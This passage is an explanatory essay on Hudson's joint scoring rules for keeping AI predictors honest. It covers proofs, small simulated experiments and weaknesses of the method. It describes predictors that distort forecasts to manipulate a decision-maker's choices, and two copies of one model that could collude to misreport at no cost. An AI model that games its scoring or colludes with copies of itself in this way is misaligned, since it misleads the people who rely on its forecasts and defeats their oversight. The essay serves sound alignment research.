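Suppose a predictor exaggerates an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is, and the decision-maker takes it. Another predictor could forecast that action truthfully without changing her decision, because she follows only the most favourable forecast. It would then beat the exaggerator and expect a score above zero, so this can't be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that a predictor understates the best action. Another predictor could forecast it truthfully, which would lead her to take it, and would again expect a score above zero.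 So in every equilibrium she takes the best action and all the predictors forecast it honestly.

Hudson also proves that the only symmetric rules that can give such incentives regardless of the decision-maker's preferences are zero-sum rules of this form. An ordinary training objective is unlikely to provide these incentives by accident, so a developer who wants them has to build them in.

The method can be fast even with a detailed list of actions. The decision-maker can divide the actions into two halves, ask how things would turn out if she chose from each half, keep the better one and repeat. A million actions take about 20 comparisons. Hudson shows that one comparison can be enough if she first asks another predictor which action she will end up taking, then compares that action with all the others as a group.

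### The experiments

Hudson tested the rule in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose with some randomness, favouring actions that looked good given the forecasts. Hudson trained the models on the logarithmic score and deliberately included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training signal.

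The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of the joint rule. In one version, the model's forecast competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, the model made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network, and these competed with each other. With ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate on the actions the decision-maker took than it did under either version of the joint rule. However, its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under both versions of the joint rule, accuracy over all the actions increased and her results kept improving.

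The manipulative model would have looked like the best of the three if judged only on the forecasts that were tested. Its errors reinforced themselves because the worse its forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the decision-maker away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

The second experiment began with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than excluding the decision from the training signal, a statistically significant difference. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as excluding the decision, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. The results changed little when Hudson varied the scoring rule, the decision rule, the number of forecasts and the use of historical data beforehand.

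The experiments show that the joint rule can remove an incentive the experimenter built in by hand. They don't test a predictor that works out for itself how its forecasts will affect a person, and no human made any of the decisions.

### Ignorant rivals, colluding rivals

The theorem depends on its assumption that every predictor knows the truth. Suppose A knows that the two actions have chances of 0.5 and 0.25, while B believes the chances are 0.2 and 0.02 and reports them honestly. If A is also honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and A beats B by 0.223. If A instead gives action 1 only 0.1, the most favourable forecasts are 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. She then takes action 2, about which B is even more mistaken, and A wins by 0.431. A no longer gains from a predictable outcome, but it does gain from one its rival can't predict, much like the trader in Demski's argument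 about paying for surprise.

Hudson regards this as less of a worry when both forecasts come from one model, because they then draw on nearly the same knowledge. But using one model also makes collusion easier. When both predictors in the table made action 1 look worse than it was, each expected a score of zero, the same as if both had been honest. The lie was unstable only because either predictor could expect to gain 0.223 by deviating alone. Two copies of one system might each reason that the other will do whatever it does, like forecasters in many towns that misreport to help one another. Neither would then expect to gain by deviating. The joint rule gives them no reason to start colluding, but if they shared some other goal, they could pursue it without losing any points.

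With larger groups, the way the decision-maker combines forecasts matters. She may not want to rely only on the most favourable forecast, and could average them all instead. Hudson proves that averaging works with two predictors if her preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with more. Suppose six predictors all give action 1 a chance of zero and action 2 its true chance of 0.25. Even if one of them instead gave action 1 a chance of 1 and action 2 a chance of zero, the averages would be only 0.17 and 0.21. She would still take action 2, the worse action, so no predictor can gain by dissenting alone.

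If several predictors could dissent together, they would profit by breaking this equilibrium, so cooperation helps here. The decision maker could also pick one predictor at random and take the action it rates highest. A single honest predictor would then sometimes get action 1 tested, and would win whenever that happened.

In equilibrium, the rule gives the predictor no reason to lie about actions the decision-maker never takes, but often no strict reason to be accurate about them either. Hudson's design can make honesty strictly better for the predictor on any action the decision-maker might take at random, and she can leave actions she would never accept out of the randomization. A regulator who would never let the bank fail might therefore get an unreliable answer about what would happen if it did.

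When a model trains on historical records, its forecasts can't affect any decision, so competing against an identical copy teaches it almost exactly what ordinary scoring does. In the comments on the post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, one participant doubted that training only on such data could instil incentives that carry over to decisions the model can influence. To teach those incentives directly, developers would have to score forecasts on outcomes those forecasts had influenced, which the Scientist AI's training rules out.
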